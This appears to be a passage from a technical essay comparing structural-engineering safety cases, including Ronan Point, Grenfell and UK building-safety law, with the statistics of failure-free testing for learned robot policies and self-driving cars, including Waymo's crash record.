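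For most structures in normal use, small changes have small effects. A beam that carries 1% more load bends about 1% further. An engineer can therefore check a few worst combinations of loads and draw a conclusion about all the milder ones, including combinations that no one has observed. A set of trials supports a similar conclusion only if there is some reason to think that the cases between the trials behave like the trials.

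Engineers can also calculate how much strengthening a beam reduces its probability of failure, without knowing which snowfall or crowd would have broken it. If the designer makes the example beam 10% stronger with the same scatter, $\beta$ rises from 3.8 to about 4.5 and the failure probability falls to about 3 in a million.

Many structures also give warning before they fail. Steel usually stretches before it breaks, so a floor may sag or a wall may crack in time for people to leave. JCSS recommends higher reliability for parts that would collapse suddenly. The JRC's *Reliability background of the Eurocodes* (2024) also describes how engineers reassess existing structures using inspections, monitoring and proof loads (deliberate test loads).

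These advantages have exceptions. A slender column can carry a growing load with hardly any visible change and then buckle. But engineers know which shapes are prone to buckling and have formulas for the load at which it starts, so they can check for it separately.

### When an assumption is wrong

The index $\beta$ covers only scatter in the quantities the engineer put into the model, not a load she forgot or a joint the builders left out. According to *EN 1990*, its failure probabilities are notional values for comparing designs and setting factors, and they need not match actual failure rates because those depend heavily on human error.

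*Human and Organizational Factors Influencing Structural Safety* (Ren, 2024) reviews research showing that human error is the main cause of most structural failures. Most of the errors occur in design and construction, in roughly equal numbers. In one survey it cites, the most common design error, at 61%, was getting the loads wrong. Extra strength may compensate for a small mistake of this kind, but the main defence is to have other people check the work. For the most important structures, the Eurocode recommends that a separate organisation check the calculations and inspect the construction.

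Ronan Point, a 22-storey block of flats in east London, was built from large concrete panels that carried the load without a separate frame. In May 1968 a gas explosion in a flat on the 18th floor blew out an outer wall that supported the corner of the flats above. That corner fell, and the falling floors brought down the corner below. Four people died. The design relied on every wall staying in place. Doubling the weight each panel could carry would not have prevented the collapse, because the explosion pushed the wall sideways and nothing else could take over its load.

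The structure of Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block in west London, stayed standing through the fire of 14 June 2017. Blocks like this rely on compartmentation, in which fire-resisting walls, floors and doors hold a fire inside the flat where it starts, so people in other flats can stay where they are. A refurbishment completed in 2016 had covered the outside with panels containing polyethylene, a combustible plastic. The fire started on the fourth floor, reached the panels and climbed the outside of the building, bypassing the barriers that should have contained it. The explanatory notes to the *Building Safety Act 2022* record 71 deaths confirmed by the coroner, and the death of another former resident the following January.

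In both disasters, the safety argument relied on an assumption that the calculation did not check. The floors of Ronan Point could carry people and furniture, but the argument assumed that the walls would stay in place. A concrete wall at Grenfell could resist a fire on one side of it, but the argument assumed that the fire had no other way around. Changes made after Grenfell was built also made that assumption less true, which can happen with any safety argument about something that people keep modifying.

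### The safety case that English law requires

After the fire, the government commissioned a review by the engineer Judith Hackitt, which found that the system for ensuring the safety of high-rise homes was not fit for purpose. Parliament responded with the Building Safety Act 2022. In England, the Act's rules for occupied higher-risk buildings apply to buildings with at least two homes and a height of at least 18 metres or seven storeys. Specification Online (2024) reported that about 12,500 were due for assessment between 2024 and 2029.

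Each building has a principal accountable person, typically the organisation that owns the structure and exterior or has to repair them. Section 85 of the *Building Safety Act 2022* requires this person to prepare a safety case report containing an assessment of the risks and a brief description of the steps taken to manage them. The law defines the risks as structural failure and the spread of fire or smoke. Section 84 of the Act requires the steps to reduce both the chance of an incident and its severity.

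The government's guidance, *Preparing a safety case report*, sets out what this means in practice. On fire, the report should cover:

- the external walls and any cladding
- the fire resistance between floors and between flats, including the places where pipes and cables pass through
- fire doors, with evidence of regular inspection
- smoke control, alarms, escape routes and the evacuation strategy.

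On structure, it should identify what carries the load and what keeps the building stable, and describe the materials, the foundations and any history of structural problems. It should also explain what surveys found, who carried them out and what remains to be done. Owners of large-panel blocks have to state whether anyone has strengthened the building since Ronan Point. If there are no records of the work, they have to explain how they determined the building's condition.

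A companion guide, *Assessing safety risks in high-rise residential buildings*, asks owners to consider what would happen if their protective measures failed or their assumptions about structural stability were wrong. Its possible scenarios include gas explosions and the collapse of several floors. The Act doesn't prescribe a method of risk assessment, so an owner can satisfy it without calculating a reliability index for the whole tower.

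The Building Safety Regulator must also approve the design of a new building before construction begins, and assess the finished building before anyone moves in. The owner then receives a record of the original design and every later change, which the Act's explanatory notes call a "golden thread" of information. Someone who proposes new cladding can use this record to find out how the fire strategy depends on the walls.

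In March 2026, the Institution of Structural Engineers (IStructE) issued a detailed guide for structural engineers, announced in *Preparing safety case reports for Higher-Risk Buildings (HRBs)* (2026). The guide covers investigations, structural behaviour, performance in fire, monitoring and the control of changes. It also shows engineers how to present claims, argument and evidence, the same parts that make up a robot's safety case. In an earlier question-and-answer session, IStructE advised engineers to justify in the report how thoroughly they had investigated the building.

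Croft and Bayliss (2026), in *Preparing Safety Case Reports for Higher-Risk Buildings (HRBs)*, explain that the guide encourages engineers to make their assumptions and limitations clear. They are lawyers at a firm that advised the Institution on the guide. They recommend that contracts state that the engineer is relying on the information supplied and the accessible areas, and does not guarantee the building's condition. This wording is partly meant to protect engineers from being sued, but it also accurately describes what they know.

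*What we learned in developing an HRB safety case process* (Schulz, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) reports that the engineering firm Arup often found the records of old buildings to be limited or inaccurate. In some buildings, the measures meant to limit fire spread or structural failure did not work as intended, or had been installed or altered incorrectly. A calculation from the original drawings would not have revealed these faults, so Arup's process includes opening up parts of the building and testing its systems.

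### Testing the comparison premise by premise

The case for a building depends on six premises. A learned policy meets some of them better than others.

| Premise | What it means for a building | Does it hold for a learned policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Known mechanism | Mechanics predicts how the structure will carry a load. | No |
| Measurable parts | Laboratories can measure what each material contributes. | Partly |
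| Composition | Engineers can combine results for the parts into a result for the whole. | Not inside the network |
| Smooth response | Small changes in load have small effects. | Partly |
| Stable loads | Past records are a fair guide to future loads. | Partly |
| Useful margins | Extra strength gives extra safety, by an amount that engineers can estimate. | For the robot's body, but not for the policy's choices |

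Engineers have no equivalent of mechanics for a policy's network. To calculate how far a beam will bend, an engineer needs its length, cross-section, supports, stiffness and load, and can ignore almost everything else about it. No one has found a similar list of properties for predicting whether a policy will grip a blue crate properly under a flickering lamp. Mechanics does apply to the rest of the robot. Engineers can calculate its stopping distance, for example, from its mass, speed and tyre grip.

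**Measurable parts.** In one way a policy is easier to measure than a building, because an engineer can read each parameter exactly, while two steel bars from the same batch differ slightly. But a parameter has no meaning apart from the rest of its network, whereas the strength of a bar means the same thing in any frame. Larger parts are more promising. AMLAS, for instance, treats a stop-sign detector as a component with its own accuracy requirements. A VLA is harder to divide this way because, as experiments by Jiang and colleagues showed, a good score for recognising objects doesn't predict which object the arm will reach for.

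**Composition.** This premise does not fully hold for buildings either. Köhler notes that partial factors control the reliability of single components and failure modes without explicitly considering how these interact. At Ronan Point, the loss of one wall caused a whole corner to collapse. However, engineers can model such a sequence once they think of it.

Suppose the warehouse robot grips crates reliably in one set of trials and drives reliably in another. These results don't show that it can drive safely with a crate, because the crate may block part of the camera's view, and the policy may never have had to steer from such images. Engineers can still combine results for parts that work independently of the policy. For example, they can add the robot's braking distance to the distance it travels before the scanner reacts.

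**Smooth response.** A policy can tolerate new lighting, as in *RoboSeed*, and still react abruptly to a small shift in an object's position, as with the spilled soup. Buildings can also respond abruptly, for example by buckling, but engineers know where to look for such responses, whereas they find a policy's mostly by trial. For some networks, mathematical methods can bound how much the output changes within a small region of inputs. This provides a little of the predictability that engineers get from the smooth bending of a beam.

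**Stable loads.** The amount of snow that falls on a roof doesn't depend on the roof's strength, and decades of weather records help engineers estimate it. For a robot, the equivalent of a load is the situation it has to handle. The robot's own errors can create harder situations, and people change how they walk once they are used to having the robot in the aisle. Even rearranging a room can invalidate old results, as in the shirt-folding experiment.

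Warehouse operators can hold some conditions stable by limiting the weight of crates, keeping the lighting constant and excluding visitors. Similarly, if a building changes use, the safety case report has to state the building's loading limits and explain how the owner prevents overloading.

**Useful margins.** Halving the robot's speed cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter, whatever the policy does. Lower torque limits and lighter crates also reduce the harm a bad decision can cause. Engineers cannot add a margin to the decision itself in a similar way. More demonstrations often improve the average success rate, but engineers cannot calculate how much 10% more would reduce the chance of a bad grip on an overfilled crate. Warnings are also less dependable than in buildings. A force sensor may detect a crate starting to slip, but a robot can move as steadily toward the wrong place as toward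 the right one, as in the experiments where $\pi_{0.5}$ repeated the movements of an earlier task.

The comparison therefore works best for the parts of the robot that engineers could have analysed before it had a learned policy. It is weakest for the policy's actions, where a maker has to rely much more on testing.

### Two objections

Calculations for bridges and buildings are also estimates, so contrasting them with the statistical evidence for a robot can be misleading. Köhler warns against treating risk as an absolute property of the physical structure, because it depends on the assumptions and simplifications of the analysis. The success of past buildings also influenced the safety factors, so the method is partly based on counting past successes.

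But the calculation gives a conditional guarantee as well as an estimate. If the model is right, the example beam will carry every load effect smaller than its resistance, including those nobody has tried. The estimate is the 7 in 100,000 probability that the load effect will exceed the resistance. An engineer who doubts the answer can measure the steel again, weigh the floor or question the model. Two thousand successful deliveries give only an estimate, and someone who doubts it can do little except run different trials. The record of real buildings also gives the method some support. Ren cites an estimated yearly collapse probability below 1 in 100,000.

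The other objection is that safety engineering is the wrong model for AI altogether. An aircraft has a huge number of parts, but engineers understand each of them, and the difficulty is managing them all. A robot with a learned policy may have a simple overall design built around one part that nobody understands, and a more careful diagram of how the parts fit together won't explain how that part works.

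This objection is right about the policy, and it explains why composition fails inside the network. It is less convincing about the whole robot, because engineers already have ways to handle parts they can't check. Schulz and colleagues advise that when a building's safety measures are hard to inspect, it may be better to admit the uncertainty, confirm that the inspectable measures are working, and add new ones to compensate. For example, an owner who can't check every hidden fire barrier might install sprinklers. Similarly, the maker of the warehouse robot can leave the policy unexplained and rely on a scanner and brakes to stop the wheels.

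This only works for hazards that a simpler device can detect and prevent. The claim about dropped crates still depends on the policy and on a count of trials.

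## What a run of failure-free trials proves

In the safety case for the warehouse robot, the claim about dropped crates depends on 2,000 trials in which no crate fell. A short calculation gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after such a record, which is always above zero.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the robot fails each trial with the same probability $p$ and the trials are independent. It then succeeds in $n$ trials in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ were 10%, it would pass 20 trials in a row about 12% of the time, so 20 trials without a failure are not enough to rule out a 10% failure rate.

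At 95% confidence, a tester rules out every rate that would give a clean run less than a 5% chance. The highest rate left is the one for which $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. For any confidence level $C$, the solution is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - (1 - C)^{1/n}$$

For 100 failure-free trials at 95% confidence, the zero-failure bound on the failure rate is $1 - 0.05^{0.01}$, or 2.95%, so a policy that fails one trial in 34 could still have passed all 100. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to $3/n$ when the number of trials $n$ is large, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

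| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 2.95% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

The 2,000 clean trials therefore support a claim of at most one dropped crate in about 670 deliveries. The maker wanted to claim one in 100,000, which would take about 300,000 clean deliveries.

The number of clean trials needed to certify a failure rate depends on the confidence level. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) calculate that an acceptance test for a supplier's black-box policy needs about 45 clean trials to certify a failure rate of at most 5% at 90% confidence. At 95% confidence, it needs 59. Published intervals also differ in their formulas and in whether they are one-sided or two-sided. For 10 successes in 10 trials, a table in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives a two-sided interval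 of 72% to 100%, while the one-sided bound above puts the lowest plausible success rate at 74%.

### Failures, extensions and false certificates

A test can continue after a failure, but it then needs more trials. To certify the same 5% limit on the failure rate at 90% confidence, GS and colleagues require 77 trials if one fails, 105 if two fail and 306 if ten fail. With 100 failures they require 2,275 trials, so the observed failure rate can be at most 4.4%. It takes more trials to show whether a policy meets the limit when its true failure rate is close to it.

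GS and colleagues suggest extending a test only while a pass still looks feasible. This saves trials, but the ordinary bound assumes that the tester fixed the number of trials in advance. A policy that fails exactly 5% of the time has about a 10% chance of passing the 45-trial test. If the tester may extend the test to 77 trials after a single failure, the policy's chance of passing rises to about 14.5%, and further extensions would raise it again. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), a paper on software testing, avoids this problem by using bounds that stay valid no matter when the tester stops, though they require somewhat more samples.

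A confidence level of 95% means that a policy whose failure rate is above the bound would have at most a 5% chance of producing the clean record. It is easy to misread this as a 95% chance that a policy that passed is good enough. Suppose a company runs the 45-trial test on 100 versions of a policy, each with a true failure rate of 5% or slightly more. About ten will pass, and all ten certificates will be wrong.

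*Certified Safety Curation* (2026) measured this effect in simulated control tasks. Its procedure was designed to issue a false certificate in at most 10% of runs, and it met that limit on every task. But on tasks where it issued a certificate in fewer than 5% of runs, nearly all of those certificates were false. A buyer should therefore ask how many versions the maker tested before one passed.

### Injuries per hour

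For injuries, hours of operation are a more useful unit than trials. If injuries occur at a constant rate $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of having none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$, and if none occur, the 95% upper bound on $\lambda$ is about $3/T$. Supporting a claim of fewer than one injury per million robot-hours therefore takes about 3 million hours without an injury. A fleet of 100 robots, each working 8,000 hours a year, would need nearly four years to accumulate that many.

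The robot would also have to be much safer than the claim requires to have a good chance of passing. At half the permitted injury rate, the fleet would have only a 22% chance of completing 3 million hours without an injury. At a tenth of the permitted rate, the chance would be 74%. A single injury would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours, or six years.

Suppose the maker retrains the policy every month and has to restart the count each time. The fleet works about 67,000 hours in a month, so a month without injuries only supports a claim that the rate is below about 4.5 injuries per 100,000 hours. That limit is 45 times the rate the maker wanted to claim. The fleet would need about 4,500 robots to reach 3 million hours in a month.

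A more basic difficulty is that operating hours are evidence about injuries only if people are in the aisles, so the staff bear the risk while the maker is still collecting evidence that it is acceptable. Before the trial starts, the maker therefore needs some other justification for letting the robots in.

### Ten billion hours

Aviation faced a harder version of this problem when computers took over flight controls. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that, if failures occur at a constant rate, a test of a system that just meets this requirement would run for about $10^{10}$ hours on average before producing a single failure.

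| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They added that such systems usually cost too much to test more than ten copies. The table also understates the testing needed, because one failure gives only a rough estimate of a rate. Under the rule of three, 10,000 copies would have to run for about 340 years without a failure to support the claim at 95% confidence.

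Butler and Finelli also examined two ways of avoiding so much testing. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an experiment they reanalysed, one program's failure probability per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend had continued, the program would have met the flight requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the last bug would have taken about 340,000 years.

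The other way is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and take a majority vote of their outputs. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, and the program runs once a second, the probability that two versions fail together is only about one in 100 million per hour. But separately written versions do not fail independently. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Proving that joint failures are rare enough takes as much testing as proving that a single program fails rarely enough. Several policies trained on the same demonstrations are even less likely to fail independently, because their training data has the same gaps.

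The warehouse claim of one injury per million hours is less demanding than the flight requirement. Butler and Finelli classify failure rates between one in a thousand and one in ten million per hour as moderate, and their argument concerns rates below that range. A maker with a large fleet could therefore test the warehouse claim in principle, if it can keep the policy unchanged for years.

### Starting from a belief

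The calculations so far use only the test record. An engineer usually knows more than that, and Bayesian statistics lets her include it. She starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates that expresses her beliefs before the test. She then multiplies the probability of each rate by the chance of the observed record at that rate, and rescales the results to add up to one.

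Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, first tried a prior that treats all failure rates as equally plausible. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability of getting through another $t$ hours is then

$$P(\text{no failure in the next } t \text{ hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After a run without failures, the system has an even chance of running as long again without one. A warehouse fleet that has just gone a month without a failure would have a 1-in-2 chance of doing so for another month, and a 1-in-13 chance of doing so for another twelve.

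Littlewood and Strigini concede that this prior is rather unrealistic, since engineers usually know something about the system. They therefore asked what prior belief would let someone conclude, after only 1,000 hours without failure, that a system has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure. In one of their examples, the observer has to put that chance at 45.8% before the test. The 1,000 hours raise it to 50%, so nearly all the confidence comes from the prior. The Bayesian method adds no evidence, but engineers who use it have to state how much they are assuming.

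They also explain that fixing bugs brings diminishing returns because the faults that cause failures most often tend to appear first, leaving the rare ones. They cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

### Four assumptions

All these calculations assume independent trials, representative conditions, an unchanged policy and a complete record of failures. Each assumption is harder to justify for a learned policy.

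**Independent trials.** Testers can make simulated trials nearly independent. GS and colleagues gave every episode a fresh random starting state and new noise. Trials with real robots may be correlated, as Gao and colleagues point out, because they share a setup or an operator, or because the robot runs continuously. In the shirt-folding experiment, the result depended heavily on which of five starting arrangements the testers used. If the arrangement completely determined the outcome, 100 failure-free trials from five arrangements would provide only as much evidence as five independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be 45% instead of 2.95%. A hundred robots in two buildings present a similar problem, because a failing lamp may affect many of them on the same day.

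**Representative conditions.** The bound applies only to the mix of situations in the test. The testers in the warehouse example packed their crates neatly. Suppose 2% of real crates are overfilled and the robot drops one in a hundred of those. Overfilled crates alone would then cause 20 times as many drops as the maker claims, and no number of trials with neat crates would reveal this.

A certificate can apply to only a narrow set of conditions. One policy that GS and colleagues tested moves a simulated robot to a goal. Under normal conditions, the upper bound on its failure rate was 3.3%, and it passed. When they added a small amount of random noise to the robot's sensor readings, the bound rose to 40%. Both bounds came from 10,000 episodes, so a larger sample would not have helped.

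A system's operational profile is the mix of situations it meets in use. Choosing tests to match this profile is established practice for conventional software, but in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2022), Dong, Huang and colleagues described it as still in its infancy for machine learning. A robot's profile is hard to write down because it includes everything its cameras might see.

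A failure rate applies only to the set of parameters that was tested. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even an ordinary bug fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a system. The only way they see to regain confidence is another long run without a failure. A bug fix at least changes identifiable lines of code, whereas retraining can alter the whole network and affect tasks that the new data did not involve.

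The bound assumes that every failure is recorded. If workers report only one injury in three, the bound on the true injury rate is three times higher. Bruises and near misses are easy to overlook, and a robot may not detect that it has touched someone.

A narrow definition of failure can also hide unsafe behaviour. In tests by GS and colleagues, a simulated car completed its task in all 10,000 episodes, which would support a failure rate of about 0.04% if only missed goals counted as failures. But the car exceeded the limit on unsafe behaviour in 19.5% of those episodes. GS and colleagues therefore count an episode as a failure if the policy either misses its goal or breaks the safety limit. This is a sensible rule for accepting a policy, but a safety case also needs separate counts of missed goals and safety violations.

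### Letting engineering evidence shorten the test

A robot's maker may have good engineering reasons to believe it is safe, such as a brake that works independently of the policy. To use this belief in an ordinary Bayesian calculation, she would have to turn it into a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate. Few engineers could justify that much detail, and the result depends heavily on it when the trials produce no failures.

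Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few statements about the prior. In the version by Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the engineer chooses a target failure rate $\varepsilon$, states her confidence $\theta$ that the system already meets it, and gives the lowest failure rate that is physically possible. Many priors fit these statements, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

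For a record without failures, the least favourable prior puts the probability $\theta$ on the target rate itself and the rest just above $p$, the rate the engineer wants to claim. After $n$ clean hours or miles, her confidence in the claim is at least

$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

Suppose the claim is one injury per million hours and the target is 100 times lower. If the maker can justify 90% confidence before the trials that the robot meets the target, about 755,000 injury-free hours raise confidence in the claim to 95%. The maker's fleet could collect them in less than a year. If the maker can justify only 10%, about 5.2 million hours are needed, which is more than the standard calculation requires. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for self-driving cars, which needed 69 million fatality-free miles with the strong belief, 476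 million with the weak one and 275 million under the standard method.

The method's conclusions are only as sound as the reasons for $\theta$. Zhao and colleagues expect much of that confidence to come from relatively simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means. A $\theta$ of 90% would be very hard to defend for a policy with nothing to restrain it. Dong and colleagues propose drawing prior evidence from tests of how well a network copes with small changes to its inputs, but their model is for networks that classify images, not ones that move a robot. These few statements also cannot support a claim of a failure rate below the target, however long the test runs.

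Zhao and colleagues also extended the method to updates. Suppose the old version of a car has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, enough to support the claim. If the engineer is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If she is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million, and if she is 80% sure, about 170 million. By the same formula, the warehouse fleet needs roughly 206,000 hours, or three months, for an update that the maker is 99% sure is no worse. This is much less than starting again would take, but if the maker updates monthly, the next update will arrive before the testing is finished.

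### When the conditions change

Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, argues that these methods, even the conservative one, can be too optimistic because they treat every mile alike. A good record from driving mostly on quiet motorways is weak evidence that a car is safe on city streets in the rain.

Popov illustrates this with an invented fleet that drives in five kinds of conditions, each with its own accident rate. Before the drive, the engineers expect 10% of the miles to be in the most dangerous conditions, and they are 41% confident that the overall accident rate is at most 0.2% per mile. The cars then drive 500 miles without an accident, 127 of them (about 25%) in the most dangerous conditions. Conservative Bayesian inference raises the engineers' confidence to 54%, and an ordinary Bayesian model that ignores the conditions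 raises it to 56%. In Popov's model, which tracks the conditions separately, it falls to 36%.

It falls because his model also uses the test miles to predict where the cars will drive in future, so the expected share of the most dangerous conditions rises from 10% to about 23%. When the expected accident rate is recalculated from his figures, it rises from 0.23% to 0.25% per mile with the new mix of conditions, but falls to 0.20% with the original mix. If the engineers had deliberately sent the cars into difficult conditions for the test, the original mix would be the right one to use, and the clean record would lower the expected accident rate.

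The example therefore doesn't show that conservative Bayesian inference generally overstates safety. Popov calls his examples contrived and acknowledges that his assumption that accident rates in different conditions are unrelated may be hard to justify. But he is right that a single total can obscure which conditions the evidence came from. If the warehouse robots worked 90% of their 3 million injury-free hours at night in nearly empty aisles, only 300,000 hours would be evidence about the day shift. The bound for the day shift would be about one injury per 100,000 hours, ten times higher than the overall bound. Recording hours by condition takes little effort and would let the maker see this difference.

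### Errors per image and failures per hour

An error rate of 5% counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, while the techniques behind current safety-critical software can keep the failure rates of critical subsystems below one in a billion. The National Academies call this gap "essentially impossible to bridge" by statistical learning alone, and conclude that engineers will have to design systems that allow for substantial uncertainty in their own perception.

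The two figures measure different things. The 5% is the number of errors per image. The National Academies give no unit for the other figure, but civil aviation usually requires fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Converting one into the other requires knowing how many images the system processes and how often an error leads to harm. A robot that examines ten images a second processes 36,000 an hour, so a 5% error rate would mean 1,800 errors an hour. Most of them might be harmless, such as confusing two kinds of box. Errors in successive images are not independent, because a network that fails to recognise a person in one image is likely to miss them in the next. If they were independent, the robot would miss a person in ten images running only about once in ten trillion attempts.

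The comparison therefore can't show how large the gap is, and a warehouse robot may not need to meet an aircraft's standard. The testing problem is a stronger argument for the National Academies' conclusion. A network might be reliable enough for a critical task, but its makers could not establish this by running it and counting failures.

Proof can replace some of the testing, however. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* calculates that showing a failure rate of one in a billion by sampling alone takes about 3 billion runs without a failure. If engineers can prove the program correct on some inputs, they only have to sample the rest. When the unproven part accounts for a fraction $w$ of use and fails at a rate $p_R$, the overall failure rate is $w\,p_R$. A proof that covers 99.9% of use would therefore cut the 3 billion runs to about 3 million, provided that engineers can obtain it and know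 how often the remaining cases occur.

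## Self-driving cars as the largest test of statistical evidence

Self-driving cars on public roads have been the one large real test of the arithmetic of failure-free trials. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far these cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. American roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far. Some other comparisons required hundreds of billions of miles. They concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went into public use.

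Paddock told GlobalSpec that no developer had then logged more than about 1.3 million miles. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, posted on an engineering mailing list, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, because crashes are much more common and because seat belts and airbags protect people whether or not a computer is driving. He estimated from Kalra and Paddock's graph that a million miles would be enough. Most later research has followed this approach.

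By the end of June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car. Its taxis operate in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

### The comparison with human drivers

Crash records are more complete for self-driving cars than for human drivers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, requires operators of self-driving cars to report even minor crashes, while people leave about a third of injury crashes unreported. Waymo therefore focuses on injuries and airbag deployments, and raises the human injury rate to account for unreported crashes. The human figures come from police records and traffic counts in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways.

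Some streets are also more dangerous than others, so Waymo's researchers divide each city into small areas and weight the human crash rate in each by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. After these adjustments, the human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a national average would be misleading in both.

The latest peer-reviewed version, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. The reduction was largest for collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles.

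| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Injury, vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% (94–98%) |
| Injury, pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% (84–97%) |
| Injury, cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% (74–94%) |
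| Injury, one vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% (36–58%) |

The counts in the top three rows are derived from Waymo's percentages and its estimates of how many crashes it avoided. The intervals are calculated as if the human crash rate were known exactly, so they leave out uncertainty about unreported crashes. That uncertainty can't explain the result, because the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74% without any correction for unreported crashes.

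### Checks by other researchers

Waymo supplies the crash reports and mileage, and its staff developed much of the method. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, used a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving self-driving cars from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this standard in about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% interval 60–75%).

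Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. Only three crashes involved cyclists, too few to show whether Waymo's rate for these crashes was higher or lower than the human rate. It could be between 0.38 and 3.69 times as high.

San Francisco shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Teoh and colleagues at IIHS put the human rate there at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, less than a fifth of Waymo's benchmark. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5 of that difference. Much of the rest probably arises because Waymo weighted its benchmark towards busy central streets, while Teoh and colleagues used the average for the whole urban area. The weighting makes sense for taxis that mostly work on those streets, but it also makes the reduction in crashes look larger.

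Insurance claims avoid the problem of police reporting. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the overall driving population. The reduction was still 90% when compared with drivers of recent cars with modern safety features, so the age of other people's cars explains little of the difference.

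Empty taxis explain more, because nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS sample, so fewer people could be hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimated that this accounts for about 42% of the apparent gap in severity between crashes of driverless and human-driven cars. But empty seats don't protect pedestrians, and airbags deploy whether or not a Waymo has a passenger. Waymo points out that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes.

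Jang's method compares the mix of crashes instead of their rate, so it needs no mileage data and can include every operator that reports to NHTSA. For the same reason, it can't show whether an operator crashes more or less often than people do. Driverless cars had smaller shares of single-vehicle crashes and of crashes where one vehicle turns across another's path. Jang used a language model to classify the crash descriptions, which operators write themselves, and their wording influenced the results. In 26 crashes where the recorded damage showed that the self-driving car had hit the other vehicle, the model classified only 7 that way.

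### Deaths

Waymo has now driven close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their figure assumes no deaths. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes, so it doesn't publish a separate count of them. It includes them in the category of serious injury or death. That category contains about three crashes, so at most about three were fatal, unless outstanding police reports add more.

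The national death rate is also the wrong baseline for city streets. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Zero or one fatal crash for Waymo would be good evidence of a lower rate, but three would not, because human drivers would have three or fewer about 15% of the time by chance.

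The large reduction in serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely, since many of the same crashes could have killed someone. It doesn't prove a lower death rate, because a car could be excellent at avoiding ordinary collisions and still have a rare fault that is usually fatal. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on the simulator. They also cover only crashes that people caused, so they provide no evidence about new kinds of crash that only a computer would cause.

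### Waymo's safety case

There was no driverless crash record before the first driverless trip, so the record could not have justified that trip. For decisions before release, Waymo relies on a safety case whose top-level claim is an "absence of unreasonable risk". It later uses the crash record to check whether that process works.

To support a safety case, engineers break down the possible hazards, set acceptance criteria, and assess the claims and evidence against those criteria. They evaluate each new configuration at three levels: the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and the company's operations. A failed sensor, a badly judged turn and a slow response from a remote assistant could all lead to harm, and engineers learn little about the other two from testing one.

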